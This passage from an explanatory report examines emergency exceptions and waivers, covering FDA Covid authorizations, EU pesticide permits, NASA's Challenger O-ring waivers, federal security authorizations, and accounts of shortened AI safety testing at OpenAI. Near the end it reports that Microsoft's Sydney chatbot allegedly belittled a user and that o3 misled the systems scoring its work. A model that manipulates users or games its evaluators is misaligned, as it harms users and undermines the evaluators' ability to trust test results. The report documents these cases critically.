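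The agency reversed the policy on 4 May, seven weeks after it began. Commercial makers now had ten business days to apply for an EUA. Their tests also had to detect at least 90% of past infections and correctly return a negative result for at least 95% of people who had never been infected.

Even a test that met this standard could mislead people. Suppose 50 people in a group of 1,000 have had the virus. The test finds 45 of them, but it also gives a false positive to 5% of the other 950, or about 48 people. More than half of the positive results are wrong. If the test is right for only 85% of the uninfected, there are about 143 false positives, and about three-quarters of the positive results are wrong. Someone who wrongly believes they are immune may stop taking precautions, so the tests could do harm even if they aren't used for diagnosis.

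Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, the FDA officials in charge of devices and diagnostic tests, later wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the March policy had been flawed. The agency had the power to end the exception and did so once it saw the results. It had opened the market out of urgency, but the many poor tests came from companies rushing to sell.

One attempted replacement was an "umbrella" EUA, which the FDA issued on 28 April and which could cover any antibody test that did well in an independent government study. The FDA revoked it in July, before any test had joined, because individual authorizations could be fitted to each product.

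The tests had moved from no review to emergency review, and most of those that kept their authorization never moved beyond it. FDA's *In Vitro Diagnostics Emergency Use Authorizations (EUAs)*, as updated in August 2026, lists 71 tests for antibodies and other immune responses. The FDA first authorized 47 of them in 2020, and only one entry shows any change since the end of 2022.

### Vaccines

The FDA applied the same legal standard to the Covid vaccines as to hydroxychloroquine but demanded far more evidence. It wanted large trials showing that a vaccine prevented at least half of cases, and safety data covering a median of two months after the final dose. The second requirement made a vaccine very unlikely before the November 2020 election, and White House officials held it up. The FDA published it anyway on 6 October.

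The FDA authorized Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine for emergency use on 11 December 2020, after a trial with about 44,000 participants. Covid-19 developed in 8 people in the vaccinated group and 162 in the placebo group, which gives an efficacy of about 95%. The FDA authorized Moderna's vaccine a week later, after a trial of about 30,000 people with 11 cases in the vaccinated group and 185 in the placebo group. The FDA fully approved Pfizer's vaccine for people aged 16 and over on 23 August 2021, and Moderna's for adults on 31 January 2022.

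The emergency route saved months here mainly by shortening the follow-up and the paperwork, since both companies were already running the trials they needed for full approval. It left some risks unknown. In June 2021 the FDA added a warning about inflammation of the heart, a rare side effect seen mostly in young men. If a side effect affects one person in 20,000, there will be about one case in a trial that vaccinates 22,000 people. Nobody could distinguish that from chance, so the FDA would also have missed the side effect if it had granted full approval based on the same trial.

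Some vaccine authorizations lasted much longer, including those for young children. The FDA revoked the last of them on 27 August 2025, according to RAPS's *FDA approves updated COVID vaccines* (2025). Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the revocation fulfilled a promise to end vaccine mandates and the Covid emergency, and no new trial result prompted it.

The approvals that replaced the authorizations were narrower, covering only people over 65 and younger people at higher risk, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA ends emergency COVID authorisations, issues narrow approvals* (2025). Pfizer's vaccine had been available from the age of six months but was approved only from the age of five. The FDA kept similar limits for the updated vaccines of 2026. Urgency led to the first authorizations, and trial data led to full approval, but the decision to end the authorizations was largely political,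 and some families lost access to a vaccine because of it.

### Tests still on emergency terms

Most Covid tests detect the virus itself. Molecular tests detect its genetic material, usually in a laboratory, and antigen tests detect its proteins, often at home. The FDA keeps separate lists of molecular and antigen tests with EUAs. The table gives the number of entries on these lists and on the antibody list, leaving out tests that single laboratories run under umbrella authorizations.

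| Type of test | Date of list | Tests with an EUA | First authorized after 11 May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular, including sample collection kits | March 2026 | About 255 | 11 |
| Antigen | March 2026 | 74 | 19 |
| Antibody and other immune response | August 2026 | 71 | 0 |

That makes about 400 open authorizations. Not all of these tests are still on sale, because a company can stop making a product without giving up its authorization. The lists also don't show that the tests are inaccurate.

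As the last column shows, the FDA granted 30 of these authorizations after the public health emergency had ended. Of the 19 antigen tests in that group, 15 also detect ordinary flu. A combined test is useful because COVID-19 and flu have similar symptoms, but by 2024 the emergency route had become a way to launch new consumer products. The same thing may be happening with mpox, which has had its own emergency declaration since 2022. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried an announcement by the US National Institutes of Health that a Roche test for syphilis, herpes and mpox had received an EUA.

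The health secretary could have ended the device declarations at any time, but Kennedy did not act until 29 June 2026. Goodwin's *HHS Sets Timeline to End COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (2026) gives the expiry dates as 26 December 2026 for devices and 29 June 2027 for drugs and biological products. The declaration for tests will have lasted nearly seven years when it expires, more than half of that time after the public health emergency ended.

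MyChesCo's *HHS Sets Timetable to End COVID Emergency Authorizations* reports that the health department said it was ending the authorizations because approved products were widely available, people relied less on emergency ones, and manufacturers had had years to prepare. None of this was new in June 2026. Urgency can explain the first two or three years of the authorizations, but not the last three.

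Commercial interest explains part of the rest. A company with an EUA could keep selling without paying for a full application that might fail. But demand for Covid tests had collapsed, so for many companies the market may have been too small to justify that cost. Because the exception had no expiry date, it could stay open without intense pressure as long as nobody had a strong reason to close it.

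The December date also has an exception. If a manufacturer has submitted a normal application and the FDA has accepted it for review by then, the agency does not intend to object to continued sales while it decides. Some tests will therefore stay on the market after their authorization has ended but before a full review is finished. This is a reasonable way to avoid shortages, as long as the FDA does finish its reviews.

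Some companies have already moved from emergency authorization to normal clearance. In September 2026, Aptitude Medical Systems announced that the new version of its home COVID test had received normal clearance (*Aptitude Announces FDA 510(k) Clearance of Next-Generation Metrix® COVID Test*, 2026). The original had been under emergency authorization since October 2022. Reviews for normal clearance usually take months, so Aptitude had probably applied before it knew the end date.

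Emergency authorizations for other devices ended much sooner. In the summer of 2021 the FDA revoked its authorizations for masks that had not met American standards, and for systems that cleaned used masks, because approved masks were plentiful again. A mask shortage is easy to measure, so it was clear when those exceptions were no longer needed, but it is much harder to tell when a virus has stopped being a potential emergency.

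### Europe's permits for banned pesticides

The European Union had a time limit of a kind that American law lacks, but governments got round it by granting authorisations repeatedly. Neonicotinoids are insecticides that spread through a plant's tissues, including its pollen and nectar. In 2018 the EU banned outdoor use of three of them, clothianidin, imidacloprid and thiamethoxam, because of the danger to bees. But Article 53 of the EU's pesticide regulation lets a national government permit an unauthorised product for up to 120 days if a danger to crops "cannot be contained by any other reasonable means".

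A 120-day permit is long enough to sow a crop, so a government that issues a new one every year can keep a banned product in regular use without breaking the time limit. Pesticide Action Network Europe, which campaigns against pesticides, counted 236 emergency permits for 14 banned substances between 2019 and 2022. Almost half of them, roughly 112, were for neonicotinoids.

The main users were sugar beet growers, who feared viruses that aphids carry. In 2020 these viruses helped to cut the French beet harvest by about 30%, and France changed its law to allow neonicotinoids on beet again. But farmers plant seed already coated with the chemical, so they have to choose it before anyone knows how many aphids will come that year. The permits therefore insured growers against a recurring risk, and the sugar industry had an obvious financial interest in keeping them.

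National governments issued the permits and could stop issuing them at any time. The European Commission could also bar a government from repeating a permit. It did so in 2020 for some uses in Lithuania and Romania, after the European Food Safety Authority examined earlier permits and found that some crops had alternatives.

The Commission then asked the authority whether 17 permits that 11 countries had granted for sugar beet in 2020 and 2021 were justified. In November 2021 the authority concluded that all 17 were, because farmers had no suitable alternative or because pests might become resistant to the ones they had. It was assessing whether farmers could manage without the three neonicotinoids, not whether the chemicals were safe. In 2018 it had found that most uses of them posed a risk to bees.

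In 2018 Belgium granted six emergency permits for neonicotinoids, covering beet and several vegetables. Pesticide Action Network Europe, another environmental group and a beekeeper challenged them, and the Belgian court referred the case to the EU Court of Justice. On 19 January 2023 the Court ruled in case C-162/21 that a government may not use Article 53 to permit seed treatments, or the sale and use of treated seeds, that an EU regulation has expressly banned.

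The Court reasoned that Article 53 is an exception to the rule that products need authorization before sale, and does not let a country override a specific EU ban. It added that the regulation puts protecting health and the environment ahead of improving harvests. The Court did not need to decide whether Belgium's emergency was real, so growers could no longer win by showing that they had no alternative. This made the ruling effective but inflexible, since it applies even in a year when the virus is severe. Emergency permits remain possible for products that are unauthorized but not expressly banned.

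Within days of the ruling, France gave up its plan to allow treated beet seed for another year. England, which the ruling did not bind, shows what might have happened without it. Ministers there permitted thiamethoxam on beet four years in a row, but only if the forecast level of virus passed a threshold. The forecast was too low in 2021, so growers could not use the chemical, but it passed the threshold in each of the next three years. In January 2025 a new government refused the application for a fifth year.

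## Waivers in spaceflight and information security

An organisation that grants a waiver is usually excusing itself from its own rule, whereas governments issue emergency permits mostly for products that somebody else sells. The best-documented example of such self-granted waivers is the series that NASA issued in the six months before it lost the space shuttle Challenger.

### The constraint on the shuttle's O-rings

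Each shuttle booster rocket was a stack of steel segments with a nozzle at the bottom. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup. The designers had expected that hot gas would never reach the rings. After flight 51-B in April 1985, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, took apart a nozzle joint and found that the first ring had never sealed. Gas had eroded it to a depth of 0.171 inches and had damaged the backup too.

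According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), NASA's Marshall centre then placed a launch constraint on the shuttle in July, which meant that an unsolved problem blocked the next flight. Under a Marshall rule from 1980, a constraint stayed in force until engineers had fixed the problem or had good reason to conclude that it would not occur on that flight. Lawrence Mulloy, the manager of the booster project, imposed this constraint but also had the authority to waive it, and he did so for six flights in a row.

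The Commission found no mention of the constraint or the waivers in any flight readiness briefing. Mulloy's testimony and the technical records show that the reasoning relied on a better leak test, a margin of safety and the backup ring.

Before a flight, technicians pumped air between the two rings to check that the first one sealed. Putty in the joint could hold back air at 100 pounds per square inch and so hide a bad ring. NASA concluded that this had happened on 51-B and raised the test pressure to 200 pounds, enough to blow through the putty. But the holes this left in the putty let jets of hot gas reach the ring. Damage at the nozzle joints had appeared on 12% of flights when the test pressure was 50 pounds and on 56% when it was 100. At 200 pounds, it appeared on 88%. Witnesses from Thiokol and NASA said they had known about this side effect. They accepted more frequent damage to be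 more certain that the ring would seal.

Engineers had estimated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had held in the laboratory, which left a safety margin of about 5%. Later tests suggested that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal. The damage on 51-B was deeper than any of these figures, but Mulloy explained that the estimate applied only to rings that had sealed.

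The backup ring was a weaker argument for accepting the risk. In December 1982 NASA officially stopped counting on it, because the joint bent open under pressure and the second ring could lose contact with the metal. Without a reliable backup, the joint broke a rule that such systems must survive a failure. NASA waived that rule in March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two officials said the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but the man who signed it denied this. Flight reviews continued to cite the backup ring as a reason to accept the risk.

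Marshall's rule called for a reason to believe that the damage would not happen again, but NASA instead gave reasons to believe that the shuttle would survive it. The damage did happen again, and only one of the six flights under a waiver came back with no sign of hot gas or erosion at these joints.

The constraint also applied only to the nozzle joint, while the joint that failed on Challenger was a field joint, between segments. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the erosion estimate had been wrong for one joint, it was suspect for the other. He answered that the higher test pressure had fixed the cause, and that the field joints were already being tested at that pressure.

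Challenger itself flew without a recorded waiver. In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to help close problems that had been open for more than six months. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, wrote a memo with 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problem, although his team was still looking for a solution. Asked why, he told the Commission, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said he rejected the request. But tracking-system staff marked the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, so the constraint did not come up in the final review.

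### Did the managers know they were gambling?

The Commission thought the waivers had come "at the expense of flight safety" and that managers had accepted a growing risk because they had got away with it before. In a conference call the night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying with the O-rings colder than 53°F. NASA officials challenged them, and Thiokol's management reversed the advice. The Commission concluded that management did this "to accommodate a major customer". Nobody had invited a safety representative to the call, and the most senior shuttle managers did not know about the objections, the constraint or the six waivers.

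Vaughan found that the waivers followed NASA's own procedure and thought the Commission had misread them. According to *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, an account of her research by the safety consultancy Aerossurance, the Commission's members took "waiving" a requirement to mean recklessly ignoring it. She and the Commission disagree more about whether people knew they were gambling than about whether there was pressure to launch. Vaughan thought those people sincerely believed the shuttle was safe.

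Vaughan's reading of the six waivers seems the better one. In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on every known case of O-ring damage and recommended that flights continue. People hiding a gamble are unlikely to have done that. But not everyone followed the rules. NASA required launch constraints to be reported to the next level of management, and the Commission found that this one had not been. Nor did everyone believe the risk was acceptable. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly warned Thiokol's head of engineering in writing that a similar failure in a field joint could kill the crew.

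Reviewing the problem one flight at a time also made it harder to see that joint damage was more common at lower temperatures. All four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below had damage in the field joints, compared with three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above. The night before Challenger launched with its joints at about 31°F, managers looked only at the temperatures of flights with damage, which showed no clear trend.

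### 3,233 waivers

After the Challenger crew died, NASA grounded the shuttle for almost three years and redesigned the field joint, which closed that exception. Many other waivers stayed open. After Columbia broke up in 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reported that the shuttle had 4,222 items whose failure could destroy it and kill the crew. NASA had waivers for 3,233 of them, or 77%.

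That share is less alarming than it sounds, because NASA granted these waivers when it could not redesign or replace a part, and many spacecraft parts cannot have a spare. The age of the waivers is better evidence that safety review had worn down. More than 36% of them, over 1,160, had gone unreviewed for the previous ten years. An engineer who accepted a risk in 1990 could not have known what the next decade of flights would reveal about it.

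The Board contrasted NASA with SUBSAFE, a US Navy programme that began two months after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963. SUBSAFE grants very few waivers. A project manager who wants to change a safety requirement needs approval from the technical organisation that owns the requirement and from a separate organisation that checks compliance. This keeps the decision away from managers who have to worry about cost and schedule. At NASA, Mulloy could waive a constraint on his own project. SUBSAFE shows that an organisation can run complex, dangerous machines without thousands of waivers, but it doesn't show how often such a structure works, because the Board chose it for its success.

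### How a security exception works

Information security staff often deal with exceptions, and many organisations have a standard procedure for them. Suppose Larkspur, the imaginary AI company, requires security updates on every server within 30 days. One old server, which stores the results of safety tests, will crash if anyone updates it.

The team that runs the server files a request that lists the rule, the server, the reason and the time needed. Security staff then rate the risk, often by multiplying a score for the likelihood of an attack by a score for the damage. Here they choose 3 out of 5 for likelihood and 4 out of 5 for damage, which gives 12 out of 25.

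Next they look for a compensating control, a substitute for the missing protection. If Larkspur disconnects the server from the internet, the likelihood might fall to 1 and the risk to 4. The remaining risk determines who has to approve the exception. A department head can accept a risk of 4, but a senior executive has to approve a 12. This is sensible, though it gives the team a reason to exaggerate how well the substitute works.

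The department head approves the exception for 90 days, and the team promises to replace the server by then. If the server is still running on day 90, the team has to ask for a renewal. In a proper renewal, staff rate the risk again and ask why the team missed its date. But if somebody just copies the old form and changes the date each time, a dozen renewals can stretch the 90-day exception to three years. Larkspur could make this less likely by sending each renewal to a more senior person than the last.

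### Permission to run a federal system

A US federal agency needs an authorization to operate before it can use an information system. A senior official reads the system's security plan, an assessment of its protections and a list of its known weaknesses, and then formally accepts the remaining risk. The list, called a plan of action and milestones, gives the planned repair, the person responsible and the due date for each weakness. A system can therefore pass the normal review with many flaws, as long as the agency promises to repair them. The authorization traditionally lasts up to three years, although agencies can replace the fixed term with continuous monitoring.

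Officials can also authorize a system with conditions, such as a shorter term or a repair by a certain date, or permit it only for testing. The Defense Department's 2014 rules allowed a high-risk system to run with conditions if a mission depended on it and the chief information officer of the relevant part of the department agreed. If the risk was still high after a year, the officer had to agree again.

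An agency can avoid all of this by letting an authorization expire and leaving the system on. In 2014 the inspector general of the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps the government's personnel records, found that the agency was running 11 of the 21 systems due for a new authorization that year without a valid one. The 11 were a minority of the agency's 47 major systems, but two of them were networks that hosted most of the systems it ran itself. The inspector general advised the agency to consider shutting down the systems without authorization. Instead, in April 2015, its chief information officer issued a memo extending every authorization that had expired or would expire by September 2016.

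That summer the agency disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. The expired authorizations probably did not cause the theft, because the intruders had used a contractor's stolen login and were inside the network before the memo. A weakness that the agency had not fixed in time was more to blame. The 2014 audit had reported that none of the 47 systems required staff to log in with a government smart card, which would have made a stolen password much less useful. The agency later made a concentrated effort to renew its authorizations, but at least 18 major systems still had no valid one at the end of the 2016 fiscal year.

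The government set up the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) in 2011 so that every agency would not have to repeat the same review of a cloud service. FedRAMP authorizes a service against standard requirements, and other agencies can then rely on much of that work. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office surveyed 24 agencies and found that their use of FedRAMP authorizations had grown from 390 to 926 in two years. But 15 of the 24 said they also used services that had not gone through the programme. One agency used 90 such services, and the other 14 used 157 between them.

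### How FedRAMP came to authorize GCC High

An agency can also authorize a cloud service itself and start using it while FedRAMP reviews the authorization. Microsoft's GCC High, a version of its Office products for sensitive government data, entered government use this way. ProPublica reconstructed the case in March 2026 from internal documents and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors. The Justice Department approved the product in early 2020 and soon deployed it across the department. FedRAMP received it for review that April.

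FedRAMP's reviewers wanted diagrams showing where the product encrypted data as it moved between servers. Microsoft said producing them for every service was too difficult, so the reviewers asked it to start with email. They never got the detail they wanted even for email, though they said Amazon and Google routinely supplied it. Microsoft says it provided the information in other forms. John Bergin, its main contact with FedRAMP, complained that the programme had no standard for the diagrams.

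FedRAMP also relies on outside assessors, whom the cloud company chooses and pays. According to a former reviewer, both firms that assessed GCC High had privately admitted they could hardly get the information they needed from Microsoft. One of them, Kratos, denies that it would ever approve a product it could not fully check.

In October 2023 FedRAMP's interim director ended the review and told Microsoft to start again. The review had lasted three and a half years, but his staff had spent only 480 hours on it, which is 12 weeks of work for one person.

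Meanwhile the product had reached other agencies and defence contractors. Microsoft asked the Justice Department for support, and at a meeting in December 2023 the department's chief information officer sided with the company against FedRAMP. She had approved GCC High herself, so she would have been exposed if anything went wrong. (Microsoft hired her in 2025 and says there was no connection.)

A new director restarted the review in 2024 with a different team. The team reviewed only two of the product's many services and found basic problems, including in how promptly Microsoft fixed vulnerabilities. It reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture" but recommended authorization because refusal would affect agencies already using the product. FedRAMP authorized GCC High on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a cover report that warned of unknown risks.

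Microsoft had a commercial interest in this outcome, but the agencies' dependence on the product seems to have decided it. In 2020, when one department was using GCC High, a refusal would have been awkward. By 2024 it would have disrupted several agencies and worried military suppliers. FedRAMP could have kept its power to refuse by limiting the number of users until the review was finished.

Microsoft says it has met the conditions and that FedRAMP never sent it the team's findings. ProPublica did not report that anyone had broken into GCC High, so the case is evidence of a lower standard rather than of harm. The lower standard may last, because FedRAMP now has about two dozen employees and its smallest budget in a decade, while it grants authorizations at a record pace. The agency that runs FedRAMP told ProPublica that its role is to make sure agencies have enough information, not to decide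 whether a service is secure enough. A 2024 White House memo had called for rigorous reviews that test companies' security claims.

### Whether outside approval prevents failures

All of this assumes that strict review makes systems safer. The main evidence against that assumption comes from DORA, a research programme at Google that surveys people who build software. Many companies send each software change for approval to a senior manager or a change advisory board, whose members do not work on the product. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports that this slowed teams down in its 2019 survey, with no evidence of fewer failed changes, which are changes that cause a problem in use and must be repaired or reversed.

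An earlier analysis had found much the same. In the 2018 book *Accelerate*, which Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes, Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim reported that outside approval correlated with slower delivery and slower recovery from failures, but not with the rate of failed changes. They concluded that outside approval was worse than having no approval process. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes had no significant correlation with performance, according to *Chapter 7*, a set of reader's notes on the book.

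DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them in large batches. Suppose each change has a 1% chance of containing a serious fault. If a team releases 20 changes separately, about 1% of its releases will fail. If it releases all 20 together, the chance of at least one fault is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The total number of faults is the same in both cases, so part of the difference comes from counting by release, but large batches also make faults harder to find because the team has to work out which change was responsible.

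A survey correlation can't show what approval does to a particular company. Companies with fragile or critical systems are more likely to set up an approval board, and DORA says that companies often add approvals after a run of failures. Suppose a board cuts the share of a bank's changes that fail from 20% to 10%, while a games company without a board has a failure rate of 10%. A survey of the two would show no link between boards and failure, even though the board halved the bank's failures. The answers also come from the people doing the work, who may dislike waiting for a board and may misremember failures.

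The failures in these surveys are mostly common and reversible, such as a web page that stops loading, so a team that releases every day learns quickly whether its checks work. The surveys are little help in judging whether review prevents rare disasters, because a board that prevented one catastrophe in ten years would barely lower the rate of failed changes. They are therefore reasonable evidence against making a distant committee approve every minor update, but weak evidence about the review of a new frontier model.

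DORA's more recent surveys cover AI coding tools. Its 2024 report estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2% fall in software delivery stability, and suggested larger batches of changes as a likely reason. In the 2025 report, greater AI use was associated with faster delivery but still lower stability. These are correlations too, and they concern how teams write code more than who approves it. But if AI lets a team produce changes faster than anyone can check them, the pressure to skip the check will grow.

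DORA recommends keeping review, with a colleague of the change's author approving it, automated tests catching common faults, and extra scrutiny for changes that look risky. It also advises companies to make the normal process fast and reliable enough for emergencies, so that they don't need a separate emergency route.

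## Testimony and leaks about skipped or shortened AI testing

NASA recorded its waivers, and federal agencies list their unrepaired security flaws. AI companies rarely publish similar records, and nearly all the testimony and leaks about skipped or shortened tests concern OpenAI. The accounts from 2022 and 2023 mostly describe ways to bypass review, while later ones describe reviews done very quickly.

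### GPT-4 in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed that their joint Deployment Safety Board had to review any model that reached certain levels of capability. According to Microsoft, the board had to do this before the model was first released or used in another product, such as the search engine Bing. Microsoft then ran a separate safety review of the product.

In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's clearance. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The New Yorker, reports that OpenAI had advised against the test. Nobody granted a waiver or argued that the test didn't need clearance.

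OpenAI's directors learned of the test by chance. As one of them, Tasha McCauley, left a board meeting, an employee asked her whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. *OpenAI #16*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher and the magazine's named source, as saying, "It just was kind of completely ignored."

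The evidence for this case is strong because Microsoft eventually confirmed it. Its spokesman Frank Shaw had first told The New York Times that the Indian tests did not involve GPT-4. Windows Central reports that OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations, but after Microsoft's confirmation the only open question is who knew about the test and when. The case also shows that a company's own summary can reveal little. Microsoft told the British government in 2023 that the board had reviewed GPT-4, which may well be true of the public launch but gives no information about the earlier test.

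The known harm is small and uncertain. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) describes a complaint that a user in India posted on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022. A Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had allegedly told the user, "No one will listen to you or believe you." Mollman could not authenticate the replies. Microsoft said Sydney was a feature based on earlier models that it had begun testing in India in 2020, so GPT-4 may not have written the replies. But in February 2023 the new Bing disturbed American users with similar outbursts, and Microsoft had to limit the length of conversations. The complaint from India was probably an early warning, which Microsoft missed or ignored.

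Microsoft had a commercial reason to hurry. Lokmat Times, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI warned Microsoft against putting GPT-4 into Bing too early, and that Microsoft employees feared ChatGPT would overshadow the new Bing. That fear explains the February 2023 launch better than it explains the Indian test, because the forum complaint came a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

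### Three enhancements and one approval

In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's board of directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, later learned that the safety board had approved only one. This account comes from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes an excerpt from a book by the reporter Keach Hagey, who relied on insiders. Gizmodo's *Anonymous Sources Detail Sam Altman’s Alleged Untrustworthiness in New Report* draws on The New Yorker's reporting to describe what seems to be the same episode, and adds that the missing approvals were discovered when a director asked for documentation. Records that could settle the matter should therefore exist, but they are not public.

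The allegation here is that Altman misinformed the directors, which is different from releasing a feature without approval. There is no known harm. It still matters for safety review, because directors can overrule a launch only if they know what the reviewers decided. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified in 2026 that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without any word to its members, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). (Zilis works for a company owned by Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, and is the mother of four of his children.)

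These early failures may not reflect a lasting decline in safety review. The safety board was new, and Toner testified that its methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

### Murati's testimony

On 6 May 2026, a federal court in California played a video deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, in Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its charitable purpose by becoming a for-profit company. She testified under oath that Sam Altman, the CEO, had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath that CEO Sam Altman* (2026) reports that she checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing".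 When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (2026).

According to AI Directory, the board did review the model because Murati made sure it went through the process. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* cites The New Yorker as identifying the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a successor to GPT-4. If so, this was a failed attempt to exempt a model through its classification, and no harm came of it. The attempt failed because one executive asked a lawyer. That is a weak safeguard, since a busier or more trusting executive might have let the model through.

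In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote memos to fellow directors about Altman's conduct, and one passage also supports her account. Gizmodo reports that the passage covers this conversation and quotes Kwon, the general counsel, as "confused where sam got that impression". Sutskever may have heard the story from Murati, so the memo and her testimony may not be independent. Kwon's reported words also fit an honest misunderstanding.

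Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, report that Altman rejected testimony portraying him as dishonest. According to The Decoder, he has also defended his changing positions on safety by saying that his field changes extremely quickly. That could justify breaking an old promise, but it does not address a dispute about what a lawyer said.

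Several people involved had reasons to damage Altman. Musk runs a competing AI business, and Murati now leads an AI company. But Murati also testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive in 2023 and had pressed the directors to justify firing him. She would probably have left that out if she were trying to ruin him.

### GPT-4o's single week

By the spring of 2024 OpenAI had its first Preparedness Framework, and GPT-4o was its first big chance to apply it. The framework called for human evaluators, including biologists with doctorates, and for outside auditors if the risks looked high enough. OpenAI had also promised the White House in 2023 that it would test new models rigorously. The Washington Post investigated how the company tested GPT-4o, in an article reprinted in the Sun Journal.

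Three anonymous people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team felt pressured to hurry the tests to meet a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began, and the testers finished in one week despite complaints from staff.

A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also anonymous but speaking for the company, confirmed that the tests took one week. He said this was enough to complete them but admitted the schedule had been "squeezed". His team had done practice runs for weeks and booked evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to study the results. The two sides agree on the main facts but disagree about whether a week was enough.

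In April the team had agreed on a fallback plan with Murati and other leaders. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This made it easier for testers to reject the newer version, because OpenAI could keep its launch date and would lose only the newer version's improvements. But the plan was useful only if a week was long enough to find the problem.

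Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She said OpenAI had held back some audio and visual features for more safety work and would allow more time in future. Two former employees criticised the company under their own names. Jan Leike, who had led a safety team, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders described safety work that was "rushed and not very solid", but he had resigned in February, so he was probably talking about earlier products.

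GPT-4o has not caused the kind of catastrophe the tests were meant to prevent, and the staff who complained had expected it to pass. However, Gizmodo links the model's tendency to flatter people to a different harm, delusions in vulnerable users, some of whom died. More days of testing whether the model would help with weapons and cyberattacks would probably not have revealed this problem.

### Days for o3

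In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to evaluate its newest models, including o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) says the report drew on eight people, some on OpenAI's staff and others at outside testing groups. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that one current tester called the change "reckless" and said the company should be getting more cautious as its models improved.

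Some complaints were about the tests themselves. OpenAI had committed to specialised tests for misuse, such as help with biological weapons. A thorough test uses fine-tuning, or training a copy of the model further on specialist material, to see how dangerous a determined expert could make it. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the company had done this only with older, less capable models. Testers also worked on checkpoints, unfinished versions that OpenAI went on training. A former technical employee called this bad practice.

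OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient, that the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models, and that no agreed standard requires fine-tuning. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson referred it to a new version of the Preparedness Framework, which was first used for the launch of o3. OpenAI reported in the o3 system card that its Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the results and that the model did not reach the High level in any category.

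METR, an outside research organisation that measures how well AI models work on their own, wrote publicly that it had evaluated o3 "in a relatively short time" and with simple tools. It added that more effort would probably have got better performance out of the model. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes the passage. Earlier that year, METR had received a checkpoint of GPT-4.5 only a week before that model's release.

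The Decoder reports that METR, even in its limited time, found that o3 would mislead the systems that scored its work. METR did not think this made the model dangerous in itself, but warned that ordinary tests could no longer reliably detect such behaviour. No known harm has been traced to o3's short review.

### Other companies and later models

Comparable accounts from other companies are rare. The best comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), which contains companies' answers to the campaign group's questions. xAI, Musk's company, said it had commissioned no independent testing for dangerous abilities before releasing the model in question. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company, said an outside tester had access for more than three weeks, but it described the testing partly as a plan and would not name the testers. OpenAI said the longest any tester had access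 to o3 was more than two weeks. The next option was more than three weeks, so the true figure was presumably between two and three. Some testers may have had only days, as the Financial Times reported, but at least one had longer.

Newer complaints are less about testing time. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute judged it the most capable model in the world on individual hacking tasks. OpenAI relied on safeguards to stop ordinary users from misusing that ability. Transformer objected in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* that outsiders could not tell whether these safeguards worked.

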